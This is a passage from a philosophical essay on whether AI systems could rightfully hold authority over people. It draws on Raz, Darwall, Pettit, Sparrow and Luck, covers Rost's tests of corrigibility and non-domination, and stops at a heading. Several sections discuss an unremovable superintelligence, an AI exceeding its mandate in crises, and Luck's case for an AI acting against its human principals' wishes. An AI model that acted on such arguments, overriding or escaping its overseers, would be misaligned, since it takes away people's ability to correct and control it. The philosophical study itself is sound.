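You and the AI disagree in 34 cases, and it is right in 27 of them. If you always follow your own judgement, you score 70, and if you always defer, you score 90. If, as a compromise, you overrule the AI in a random half of your disagreements, you score 80, from the 63 cases where you are both right plus half of the 34 disagreements. You therefore give up half of what you could have gained by deferring.

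The score of 80 doesn't depend on the mistakes being independent. When two people disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so splitting their disagreements at random gives the average of their two scores.

Raz made this argument in general terms in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He pointed out that someone who gives extra weight to an authority's view but sometimes goes against it will do worse than someone who always follows the authority. His argument assumes that the person has no other relevant information. In the example, you know how often you and the AI are right overall, but not which seven of your disagreements you would win.

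People often do have some idea. Himma argues that if you can get the benefits of an adviser's knowledge by giving the advice great weight, it is better to do that and keep your right to judge for yourself. He mentions cancer patients who check their doctors' recommendations against the latest research, which a generalist may not have had time to read. In the example, suppose that in four of the disagreements you know something nobody told the AI, such as how you reacted to a similar drug as a child, and you are right in three of the four. If you overrule the AI only in those four cases, you gain three and lose one, and your score rises to 92.

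Overruling the AI therefore makes sense only if you would be right more than half the time when you did. Himma accepts that some people would fail this test. A patient who isn't competent to assess her doctor's advice could make a disastrous mistake by second-guessing it, and she may do best to treat it as final. He is tempted to think that people are seldom in a good position to second-guess an authority, though he regards this as an empirical question. For AI, the answer will presumably vary by subject and change as the systems improve.

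It also depends on whether people judge cases alone or together. Suppose three people, each right 70% of the time and making independent mistakes, consider the same case. If all three disagree with the AI, they are right about 59% of the time, so they should overrule it. If there were only two people and both disagreed, they would be right only about 38% of the time. The group of three does best by following the AI unless all three object, which gives the group a score of 91. A hospital that compares its program with each doctor separately could easily miss the value of doctors' combined judgment.

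### Whether the subject must be able to tell

You can defer sensibly in the example because you know both scores. In reality, a patient may not know how good the program is, or may be quite wrong about it. Philosophers disagree about whether something can have authority over her in Raz's sense if she can't know that it qualifies.

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz argues that the point of having an authority is to improve how well we follow reason, and that an authority can't reliably do this if we can't reliably identify it. He concludes that "to exist authorities must be knowable", which seems to rule out authority for an AI whose superiority we can't reliably recognise. Kirby takes Raz's condition to require that the subject believes the authority qualifies, and that a reasonable amount of inquiry would support her belief. This fits Raz's claim that people who accept an authority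 still rely on themselves, since they use their own judgement to decide whom to follow.

But in an essay on political disagreement, Raz argues that a government can have authority over people who sincerely and persistently reject the principles it rests on. He gives Nazis and religious extremists as examples, and says they are among the people we need a government to control. Kirby argues that Raz can't hold both views. If subjects must be able to recognise an authority, a government loses its authority over many of the people who most deeply disagree with it. If they don't have to be able to recognise it, Raz can no longer say that accepting an authority is always an exercise of one's own judgement.

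Raz's suggested solution is that people with normal capacities could "in principle" understand why a sound government is justified, even if some of them never will. Kirby finds this mysterious. Suppose Robert Nozick's libertarian theory of the state were true, and his rival John Rawls had studied it carefully and remained unconvinced. One could insist that Rawls would have accepted it if he had held different beliefs, but Kirby argues that one could equally say his dog would have accepted the theory if it had been a libertarian philosopher.

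If a subject must be able to tell whether an authority knows better, an AI has authority only where people can check how well it does, and Rost thinks a radical gap in ability would threaten their capacity to check. If the subject needn't be able to tell, an AI could have authority over people who couldn't distinguish it from a machine that sounded equally confident but was wrong about everything. They would have a duty to obey one and not the other, which they could fulfil only by luck. Raz's later view that authorities must be knowable therefore seems better for AI, although he may have to give up his answer to the extremists if he holds it.

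Checking is hard even for a well-informed subject. Placani points out that such a subject may be unable to say whether acting better on her reasons is worth more than deciding for herself, because the two values may have no common measure. What counts as acting better may also be vague. For example, a treatment that adds eight months to a patient's life but leaves her too tired to see her friends could be better or worse for her.

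Another of Placani's objections applies even when the subject knows the scores. A good record gives the subject a reason to act as if the authority were legitimate, but people often act on an assumption without believing it. You could follow the AI in all 34 disagreements to be correct more often, without ever thinking it had any right to direct you.

### From deference to enforcement

Suppose you stop deferring to the AI and go back to your own judgement. Your score falls from 90 to 70, and the AI sends someone to make you take the treatment. The lower score shows that you have been foolish, but it doesn't explain why the AI would be entitled to force you. Most people think adults are entitled to be fairly foolish about their own affairs.

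The philosopher Stephen Darwall uses the example of a financial expert to make a similar point. He would save for retirement much more sensibly if he treated her instructions as binding, so she appears to pass Raz's test. But if he spends the money on a boat, he hasn't wronged her, and she has no standing to demand that he save it. *The Role of Authority* argues more generally that being able to play an authority's role is not enough to have authority. A diner who cooks better than the chef doesn't gain the right to give orders in the kitchen. On this view, we should look at actual roles, such as chef, teacher and parent, and ask whether the practices they belong to are justified.

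Himma takes the argument further by considering an adviser who is never wrong about morality. Suppose this adviser tells you to return a bicycle you have stolen. You already had a duty to return it, because it belongs to someone else, so the adviser has reported a duty without adding one. If you keep the bicycle, you wrong its owner, but you don't commit a second offence by ignoring the adviser. Himma concludes that nobody may punish you merely for disobeying the adviser. If a perfect record can't create a right to punish disobedience, a score of 90% can't either.

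He supports this with the example of parents and children. If a neighbour's child steals from you, the child has wronged you, but it would ordinarily still be wrong for you to punish the child yourself. That is up to the parents, whom the child has a duty to obey. So the fact that someone has done wrong, even to you, is not enough to give you the right to punish them.

The obvious counterexample is a rule that coordinates people. Drivers have no duty to keep left until an authority chooses that side, so its directive seems to create the duty. Himma replies that someone who drives on the wrong side does wrong by endangering other drivers, who are relying on everyone to follow the rule. The source of the rule matters only because people will in fact follow it. This seems right, and it is especially helpful in thinking about machines. A traffic light can give a driver a duty to stop even though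 it has no knowledge. If an AI managed a city's junctions, drivers would have similar duties, but these would come from the presence of other cars and would be just as strong if the AI were unintelligent.

The argument is weaker where Himma assumes that force is permissible only against someone who is morally at fault. Health officers may sometimes confine a person with a deadly infection who has done nothing wrong. An AI might be by far the best judge of who was infectious, and officials might be right to act on its findings. Even then, the danger to other people would justify the confinement. The AI's accuracy would help show that the danger was real, but it would not give the AI the right to confine anyone.

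To test whether good decisions are enough for legitimacy, Himma imagines two countries. In Coercia, the officials never make a mistake, and the law requires exactly what reason requires. But they despise their subjects as an "inferior race" and never listen to them, and the subjects would overthrow them if they could. The officials of Consentia are no wiser than anyone else, but the citizens elect them, can remove them, and get a real hearing. If the normal justification thesis is taken as a sufficient test, Coercia's government is legitimate, and the thesis gives no support to Consentia's. Himma thinks Consentia's government has the better claim to legitimacy.

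The example is somewhat unfair, because the officials' racism would put most readers off Coercia whatever they thought about expertise. If the officials were polite rather than racist, still no one could question or dismiss them, and the subjects would still want them gone. Many people would still think Coercia lacked a right to rule, though perhaps with less confidence, because it would have no bad laws.

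Himma also complains that the thesis doesn't limit what an authority may regulate, even how adults kiss, or how harshly it may punish. Raz has a good answer to the complaint about kissing, because the independence condition keeps authorities out of matters that people should decide for themselves. But the condition doesn't limit punishment. Hardly anyone needs to decide for himself whether to park in front of a fire hydrant, so an authority could pass every part of Raz's test on parking and then execute people who parked there. Raz could reply that his theory is about when we have a duty to obey, and that penalties need a separate justification. Himma admits that the passage he relies on mentions only what governments claim and doesn't explicitly mention force. But with this reply, Raz would accept that knowing better doesn't by itself justify enforcement.

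Other critics think Raz leaves out the relationship between rulers and the people they rule. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test of legitimacy for political authorities. According to the journal's summary of Raz's *The Problem of Authority*, the most common moderate criticism is that legitimate political authority requires a special bond, and Raz considers whether consent, or identification with or membership of a community, could create one. As Kirby explains, Raz holds that consent and respect generally can't justify an authority that fails the service conception's own tests, and can at most make the difference for a regime that very nearly passes.

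If Raz is right, citizens couldn't make an incompetent AI legitimate by voting for it, and a competent one wouldn't need their votes. The second claim is hard to believe where force is involved. When citizens elect a government and can remove it, there is at least some answer to who put it in charge, but there is none for a machine that merely outperforms them. A competent AI might also lack authority for a different reason, since Himma's *The Nature of Authority* (2024) holds that only personal beings can issue authoritative directives.

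Raz's theory still gives people good reason to defer to a machine in some matters, but fewer than one might expect. Raz thinks that even a reasonably just state has less authority than it claims, because it may know more about a subject than some citizens but not others. He suggests, for instance, that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, although most of her neighbours are.

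The same would be true of the hospital's program. The patient has no medical training, so she has good reason to accept its diagnosis and usually to take the drug it recommends. A kidney specialist who does better than the program on a rare inherited disease should trust herself on that disease and perhaps follow the program on everything else. Neither has much reason to defer to it about whether another year on dialysis would be worth living through. If the manufacturer replaces the software, the hospital will have to test the new version before anyone has the same reason to trust it, because the program's record will be from the old one.

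## Whether benevolent or elected AI rule would still be domination

The officials of Himma's Coercia never made a mistake, but they despised their subjects and nobody had chosen them. A defender of AI rule could remove both faults by imagining a program that is just as accurate, cares about the people it governs, and took charge because they voted for it. Rule by such a program is much harder to fault. Republican philosophers object that even a kind ruler can dominate people, and that an election helps only if the voters keep control of the winner afterwards.

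### The horse with a loose rein

Philip Pettit has done more than any other living philosopher to explain this view. In *Republicanism* (1997) he gave three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, illustrates the first condition with Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins whenever he changes his mind.

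Interference is "arbitrary" in this sense if whoever interferes can do so at will, without having to respect other people's interests as those people see them. Even careful and wise interference can therefore be arbitrary. An employer who can sack you whenever he likes dominates you. A tax inspector interferes with your spending, but she doesn't dominate you if voters control the law, because she can take only what the law allows and you can challenge her bill before a tribunal.

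Pettit also suggests a rough check, the "eyeball test". People who are free in his sense can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer than the other. As Sparrow notes, the test directly shows only whether people feel dominated, so relying on it means assuming that they usually judge their relationships accurately. The contented patients in the hospital's third year might pass it only because nobody has told them that the ward can no longer overrule the program.

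Critics object that Pettit's conditions make domination too common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours and a carer who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. If having such power is enough for domination, then domination is everywhere and hardly worth worrying about. A common fix is to count only what someone could do without risking punishment. The giant would go to prison for attacking his neighbours, so he doesn't dominate them. A superintelligence that nobody could punish would still dominate people even with this change.

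### Sparrow's argument and the friendly dictator

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that we would want to be the family pet and have someone take care of us all the time. Sparrow thinks this would be a disaster for human freedom, however good the care. Luck sets out his argument roughly like this:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
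4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The third premise depends on the claim that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices. Sparrow points out that a dictator who acts only for his subjects' good is still a dictator, since they are free only as long as he allows it. The same would apply to a superintelligence that interfered only for our good.

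A better reply is that a friendly AI could ask us what we want and then carry it out, as civil servants carry out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow accepts that AI can help us in this way, but he thinks power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". This means that a government has to listen to citizens, justify itself in terms they accept, and lose power if it fails to convince them. Citizens can ultimately check a government because they can overthrow it. The people who worry most about making AI friendly want it to be friendly because they believe a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If they are right, we would have no way to remove it, however carefully it listened to us.

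A superintelligence might also find it difficult to listen to people. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them.

Sparrow expects that people under such a machine would have good reason to flatter it, much as cats and dogs try to please the people who feed them. They would also find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react.

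Sparrow's argument depends on the assumption that nobody could stop a superintelligence. He takes this assumption from the writers he is criticising, so it is fair to use it against them. But someone who thinks people could keep the ability to switch a superintelligence off can accept Pettit's account of freedom and still reject the third premise.

### Should we hope that there is no God?

Luck compares AI development to a flight to explain why Sparrow's argument matters. People board planes despite the small risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for were a hijacking that ended after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without working out the odds. If Sparrow's argument succeeds, a friendly superintelligence would be like that hijacking, a best case that is still bad enough to refuse.

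Luck objects that Sparrow's premises would also show that we should hope God does not exist, a conclusion that would surprise many people, including atheists who wish they were wrong. To avoid disputes between religions, Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of a God who can do anything, knows everything and is perfectly free. Swinburne infers that this God is perfectly good, since God would know which action was best and nothing irrational would prevent God from doing it. Even so, humans could not control or remove such a God, or look God in the eye as equals.

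Some people would accept this result. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God, and suspected that many others shared his problem with "cosmic authority". Sparrow could also point out that a superintelligence, unlike God, is something people would build. A company that builds one puts everybody else under the machine's power without asking them, and they can object to that decision even if the machine turns out well. Luck's version of the argument leaves out this objection because it concerns only what we should want to exist.

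### Two futures and a parent

Luck prefers to give up the first premise. He describes two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps humans transform themselves, and they become decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, so the humans eventually destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it stops them.

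The future in which the AI stops the attack is better, even though the AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have while something is still able to stop us when that is right. He accepts that preventing a harm isn't always worth the loss of freedom. For example, it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette.

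A republican could prefer the same future without giving up the first premise, since the aliens' freedom presumably counts too, and there is much more freedom in total if the attack never happens. A republican could also say that the AI was right to intervene but should have had to answer to someone, as a police officer does. But if it answered only to the humans, they would have switched it off before it could save the aliens. It would need to answer to the aliens as well, and Luck's story has no institution that would let them hold it to account.

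Luck takes a more ordinary case from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children. Removing this power would require making it impossible for parents to misuse their position without being punished, and that would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She thinks we should aim for the least dominating way of raising children that still provides these. Luck uses the case to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, without claiming that adults are like children.

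Parental power is supposed to end. A six-year-old can expect to be free of most of it in twelve years, and until then teachers, doctors and courts can step in. A superintelligence that nobody could remove would rule with no end date or outside supervision.

Sparrow could keep all his premises by hoping that there is no God and insisting that we should not want even the AI that saves the aliens. Or he could weaken the second premise, so that we have a strong reason to want nothing to dominate us, but one that other reasons might outweigh. This seems closer to what he believes. He says that a concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, and he admits that we might sometimes have to agree to become AI's pet. If he does accept the weaker premise, he and Luck mostly disagree about how much freedom is worth giving up for the benefits, and about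 whether we could trust the machine.

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reject Luck's approach as highly problematic if we understand how a superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't. Luck needs an AI that interferes only for the right reasons, and people who didn't understand the AI could hardly tell whether it met that condition. The objection is less obvious if we do understand it. Perhaps people who understood the AI well enough to predict it could also adjust it, in which case its builders would be deciding how much freedom was optimal for everyone else. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

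### An AI that could not want to harm us

Many researchers hope to build an AI that will never want to harm people. Sparrow thinks that even if this were guaranteed, we would be dominated, because the AI could still harm us if it wanted to. He makes an exception for an AI designed so that it could never want to act against our interests, but he isn't sure that we could build one or that something with such fixed desires would count as an agent.

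His doubt about agency seems too strong. Luck points out that most people can't want to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent. Swinburne's God also can't want to do wrong.

Pettit allows a similar exception but defines it narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that something inside a powerful agent can reduce domination only if it disables the agent as a deep neurosis does. A violent man too afraid to leave his house has no power to attack people in the park, but one who has sincerely promised to stay at home still has that power. An AI that couldn't form a plan to hurt a human would be like the man who is too afraid to leave, and on this view it wouldn't dominate anyone in that respect.

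The exception would still be narrower than it seems, because the AI would act on some definition of harm. An AI that could never want to harm us might think that smoking harms us, and lock up the cigarettes. It would then be interfering in our choices based on its own view of our interests, which is what Pettit means by arbitrary interference. To avoid dominating us, it would have to be unable to interfere without our permission. Sparrow warns that the more firmly we fix an AI's idea of our interests, the more likely that idea is to diverge from our own.

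Someone must also write the definition, and whoever can rewrite it may have the power that the machine lacks. The same issue arises with much simpler software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where algorithms set workloads and cut the pay or hours of people who fall short, usually with no way to appeal. Most republicans think only agents can dominate, but if the algorithm isn't an agent, they can still say that the company dominates its workers through it. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to domination in the republican sense.

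A machine could be far more able than we are without having any power over us. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) discusses a critic who thinks the state should fight inferiority, or subordination, rather than domination. Being less able doesn't seem enough to make someone subordinate, since nobody is subordinate to a chess program just because it always wins. If it were enough, the critic's view would require the state to oppose even a machine with no power over us.

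### Electing an AI for five years

Suppose a majority elects an AI to govern for five years. If the voters know roughly what they are choosing, and can really remove the AI when its term ends, the election seems about as valid as any other. Pettit's theory also requires citizens to share control over the government between elections, for instance through courts and a free press. Those checks could apply to an elected AI too.

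However, a time limit protects people only if they can enforce it. The Romans sometimes gave one man almost unlimited authority in an emergency, for at most six months. Rost cites Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost argues that such men gave up power because their advantage over other Romans was limited, their society expected them to go, and staying would have had severe consequences for them. Julius Caesar, who had a loyal army, became dictator for life in 44 BC. A superintelligence might be in a stronger position than Caesar, and it would not face social pressure from neighbours to leave.

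Voters might also make the arrangement permanent without meaning to. Rost describes how a legislature that sees the AI doing well in one area might reasonably give it another. A pandemic or a financial crash could then lead the AI to exceed its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards if it worked. Each decision could be democratic, but after thirty years there might be no officials left who knew how to run a tax system or a power grid, so voting the AI out would cause blackouts.

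Dahl's worry that people under a guardian would lose the practice of governing themselves also applies to a benevolent AI. Mill raised the same worry in 1861 about a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed all the affairs of a passive people. If they were right, the longer a good AI ruled, the less able people would be to take over from it, even if it never resisted.

### Free not to be free

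The majority might vote to make the AI's rule irrevocable. Mill discussed a similar choice by a single person in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should normally let adults make their own bargains, even foolish ones, but should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. The principle of freedom, he wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Mill reasoned that we leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty in a single act.

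Mill didn't need Pettit's theory to reach this conclusion. Beaumont explains in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* (2019) that Pettit believes he has refuted Mill's claim that coercion can reduce people's freedom of choice even when it isn't domineering. The argument against slave contracts doesn't depend on which of them is right.

People make other choices that they can't undo, such as donating a kidney, having children or moving to a country from which they can't return. But a kidney donor still decides what to do tomorrow, whereas a slave doesn't. An irrevocable vote for an AI that could regulate anything would be more like the slave contract, however gently the AI ruled, while an irrevocable vote for one with a very narrow task, such as steering asteroids away from the Earth, would be more like donating a kidney.

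Not everyone accepts Mill's argument. Robert Nozick, who thought that people own themselves, held in 1974 that a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery. But even on Nozick's view, nobody may sell another person. If 60% of a country voted for irrevocable AI rule, they would have no right to give up the freedom of the other 40%.

Majorities often outvote minorities, and the losers normally have to live with the result. Pettit uses what he calls the "tough-luck test" to judge when this is acceptable. Roughly, the losers should be able to regard the decision as bad luck, and not as the work of a hostile will that controls them. Someone who loses an ordinary election can usually see it that way, because the winners are bound by the same laws and she may win next time. If the vote to put an AI in power were irrevocable, the minority would have no later chance to win. They also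 couldn't easily opt out, because the AI would have power over them anywhere in the country.

The vote would also bind people who weren't born when it took place. Locke held that a father's promises can't bind his grown-up children. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and he proposed that every constitution and law should lapse after that.

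Few countries have followed Jefferson, and most people live under constitutions they never voted for, but they can usually amend them. If one generation refuses AI rule, its grandchildren can still choose it, whereas they could not undo an irrevocable acceptance. That is a good reason to refuse, even for people who think the AI would probably govern well. It would matter less if refusing meant human extinction. People might then be justified in accepting permanent AI rule, though the emergency would justify it better than any right to decide for everyone after them.

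### Six tests for a limited superintelligence

Rost considers a more modest arrangement, in which a superintelligence has a defined task, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty. Human governments would keep all their other powers and could suspend or dissolve the AI, and its mandate would need regular renewal. He also assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job. He then applies six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research, and considers the arrangement inadequate if it fails any of them.

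| Test | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
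| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability and would appear however people built the system. He thinks the failures of subsidiarity and resilience are at least familiar kinds of problem. An independent body could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate, and several AIs that checked each other would be less dangerous than a single AI that everything depended on.

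Rost is less hopeful about legitimacy and non-domination. The legitimacy test uses John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires that citizens can follow the justification for the power exercised over them. Rost distinguishes opaque AI reasoning, which we lack the tools to read, from incomprehensible reasoning, which no human could follow even with perfect tools. Better engineering could fix opacity but not incomprehensibility. The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform an institution or replace its officials. But if people can't control the AI because it is so much more able than they are, changing its legal powers wouldn't help.

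Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible because its advantage comes from thinking in ways that humans can't. This seems hasty. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that her colleagues can check in a week, and a superintelligence might likewise find good reasons that we could follow but would never have found. It might also give us reasons that we could follow but that had little to do with its decision, which would be harder to detect than incomprehensibility. Rost accepts that if the problem is only opacity, existing theory can explain the failure of legitimacy.

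Another possible objection is that the tests guarantee the result, since they come from democratic theory and the AI is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost replies that he hasn't rigged the tests, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. That shows they can tell human institutions apart, but not that they are fair to a machine. His paper is also a single-author preprint, and he runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, so the paper's classifications are best treated as proposals.

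### Central banks, courts and checks that fail together

Rost argues that the checks on power depend on each other. Many people accept that unelected central banks set interest rates. As Rost explains, a central bank publishes its minutes, its governor has to testify before the legislature, and politicians choose the governor's successor. If the minutes are obscure, legislators can still question the governor, and if the answers are evasive, they can still appoint someone else.

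He argues that these checks would all weaken with a superintelligence, because each requires humans who can independently evaluate what it does. Citizens must understand its reasons, a legislature must judge its performance, and people must know when to contest its decisions. If they can't, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination are all at risk.

Suppose a bank faces three checks, each of which misses one abuse in five. If the checks fail independently, all three miss only one abuse in 125. If they all rely on the same economist, who misses one in five, the bank gets away with 25 times as many.

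The claim is plausible but probably too strong. Rost describes the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as a case in which several human safeguards failed together, so such failures aren't unique to superintelligence. People can also sometimes stop what they can't evaluate. Most voters couldn't assess a central bank's economic model, but they can see that prices have doubled and vote for politicians who promise a new governor. Similarly, no one needs to understand an AI for its mandate to expire after five years. But people would have to be able to enforce the deadline, and if they couldn't judge the AI's work, they might dismiss a good AI or renew a bad one.

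The comparison with central banks therefore supports giving an AI narrow tasks whose results people can check for themselves, and Rost suggests something similar. The comparison gives much less support to AI rule over matters such as education, where people may not know for decades whether a policy has worked and will still disagree about what counts as success. The AI might also influence the measures by which people judge it, which would undermine the track record that Raz's theory relies on.

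Courts also have power over elected governments, but they usually explain their decisions. Rost points out that a patient citizen can follow even a tedious 200-page judgment because she and the judge think in broadly the same way. His example of a machine in court is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although the company kept its workings secret. But the court required warnings about the program's limits and said the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

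People could have understood how COMPAS worked if its method had not been secret, yet the court required only a warning about it. Keeping the program in an advisory role works only if judges can and do disagree with it. As the hospital's doctors found in the second year, people may stop disagreeing with a program long before anyone gives it the power to decide.

Courts have another limit that an AI ruler might lack. Alexander Hamilton observed in 1788 that judges depend on other people to carry out their judgments because they control neither the army nor public money. An AI that decided cases but left enforcement to human officials would have the same limit, as long as those officials were willing to refuse. If the AI also ran the police and the payroll, nobody could block its decisions by refusing to enforce them.

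## Whether a machine can hold authority or only be obeyed

People would certainly obey an AI that ran both the police and the payroll. Some philosophers would still deny that it ruled them by right, however well it governed and however many of them had voted for it. They think a machine isn't the kind of thing that can have a right to give orders, so that talk of rightful AI rule is a category error. Their argument goes roughly like this:

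1. Whatever holds authority over people must be able to claim a right to direct them, give them reasons for its orders, and answer for those orders afterwards.
2. A tool can do none of these things.
3. AI systems are tools.
4. So people can obey an AI system, but it can't hold authority over them.

If the argument is sound, making a machine more accurate or more benevolent won't give it authority. People who make the argument often leave out its premise that AI systems are tools, which is the premise most likely to become false.

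### The alarm clock

The best-known support comes from Stephen Darwall, who thought he wouldn't wrong his financial adviser by buying a boat against the adviser's advice. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) explains his view with an example. If a man is standing on your foot, your pain gives him a reason to move that anyone could notice. When you demand that he move, you give him a further reason, which Darwall calls second-personal, because he now has to answer to you if he stays put. Darwall thinks that authority, valid demands, second-personal reasons and accountability can only be explained in terms of each other, and that facts about good results can't create any of them. He also thinks that people who make demands on each other have to treat each other as free and rational.

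Darwall then imagines an alarm clock with a recorded voice that says "You must get out of bed now!" You might do best to treat the recording as binding, but he denies that the clock has authority over you or that anyone could blame you for disobeying it. He seems obviously right, but the example is weaker support than it first appears for the claim that attributing authority to a machine is a category error, because Darwall says the same about a person you hire to stand by your bed and give the order. That person has a mind and can explain himself, so the problem he shares with the clock is a lack of standing. The part of Darwall's theory that would exclude every tool is the requirement that both sides treat each other as free and rational, since a clock can't treat its owner as anything.

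Star and Delmas disagree with him even about the clock. They imagine a man who hires a life coach to make him more disciplined. The coach's order to get up at seven helps the man do what he already has reason to do, so they think it binds him, though they wouldn't blame him for sleeping in. They see no reason why a clock couldn't have authority on the same basis. But they are using "authority" in a very general sense. The man would wrong nobody by going back to sleep, and nobody could fine him for it, so the clock still has no right to direct him.

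They also compare the coach with a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about you and now tells you how to change your life. Many people would say that only the coach could have authority. A follower of Darwall can say this is because you made a contract with the coach. Star and Delmas, who defend Raz here, say it is because you have good grounds to trust the coach but not the stranger. The two explanations give different results for an AI with a long public record of accuracy that you never agreed to follow. You would have grounds to trust it, so it might have authority on Raz's account, but you would have no contract with it.

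### Taking responsibility for an order

Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, asks what would entitle one person to demand deference from another. Suppose that you are hiking with a friend who is a doctor, far from any phone signal, and you find some unconscious hikers with critical injuries. Adams thinks your friend can give you orders because the situation meets four conditions:

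- You already have a duty, here to help the hikers, that outweighs your right to decide for yourself what to do.
- You are more likely to fulfil this duty by following her orders than by using your own judgement.
- She understands and accepts that she has authority, along with the responsibility that comes with it.
- She is trustworthy enough for what is at stake, which means that she is competent and has the right motives. A doctor who mainly wanted to study hiking injuries would fail this condition.

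Suppose that instead of the doctor you have a medical program that works offline on your phone. You still have the duty, and the program's instructions are probably better than your guesses. But if the program is only a tool, it can't accept responsibility for what you do on its instructions, so it has no authority over you. You should still follow the instructions, because that is the best way to help the hikers. As with Himma's stolen bicycle, ignoring them might wrong the hikers but not the program. Adams makes a similar point about a government that doesn't recognise its responsibilities to citizens. People might still have to follow its rules on storing industrial chemicals, because they are a good guide to safety, but the government would have no standing to demand obedience.

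Some reviewers objected that accepting responsibility might be part of commanding well, not a condition of having authority. Adams replies that parents who abuse a child lose their powers over that child, so those powers depend on accepting a duty of care. This example better supports a requirement to behave well than a requirement to understand one's role, because a cold, indifferent parent who fed, schooled and protected a child would normally keep custody. If good conduct is enough for parents, it is less clear why an authority has to understand its role, and a machine might be capable of good conduct.

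### Signs, statutes and licensing boards

A simpler reason for calling AI a tool is that it has no mind. *Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, calls it a category mistake to attribute thought or understanding to programs, and holds that more computing power will never change this. On this view, understanding depends on having a body and living in a world that language makes intelligible. If that is what understanding means, programs don't have it. But this doesn't show that authority requires understanding, and many things that give people binding orders have none.

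A traffic light or a speed-limit sign is the easiest case of an object with authority, but that authority comes from the government that installed it. Drivers would obey a prankster's perfect copy of a sign just as readily, but once they found out, they would have no duty to obey the prankster.

It is too much to require that everything that issues an order be able to explain it. A statute can't answer an objection, and the people who passed it may all be dead, but it still binds people because courts can interpret it and a legislature can repeal it. An English jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and nobody can punish the jurors for getting it wrong, yet the verdict can send someone to prison. An appeal court can correct some of these mistakes. It is more plausible to require an explanation from the institution as a whole.

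Adams accepts something like this for officials. A bureaucrat's authority comes from her office, and she may exercise it even by accidentally stamping an order. If an accidental stamp can bind people, a machine's stamp presumably can too, as long as the institution behind it has authority and takes responsibility for the result. An AI could then give binding orders on someone else's behalf, as a road sign does.

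Corporations and parliaments are harder for the argument, because they seem to hold authority of their own without having a single mind. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, draw on work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that organisations can be agents if they stay coherent enough for other people to know what to expect from them. This doesn't happen automatically. Suppose that a board of three must grant a licence if the site is safe and the town needs the project, and must otherwise refuse it:

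| | Is the site safe? | Is there a need? | Grant the licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board is inconsistent even though each of its members is consistent. An applicant who asked for its reasons would learn that it had found the site safe and the need real but still refused the licence. The board can avoid this by voting only on safety and need and letting those results determine whether it grants the licence. This procedure would let it justify its decision, even though it still wouldn't have a mind of its own. So even if an AI has no mind, that alone doesn't show that it can't hold authority.

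A defender of the argument could reply that Anna, Ben and Carla all have minds. They can see that they have treated someone badly, and they can lose their seats for it. Perhaps an institution with authority need not have a single mind of its own but must include some minds. This requirement is more plausible. A ministry that used an AI would meet it through its staff, but an AI that had replaced the whole staff would meet it only if it had a mind itself.

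### An AI that gives reasons

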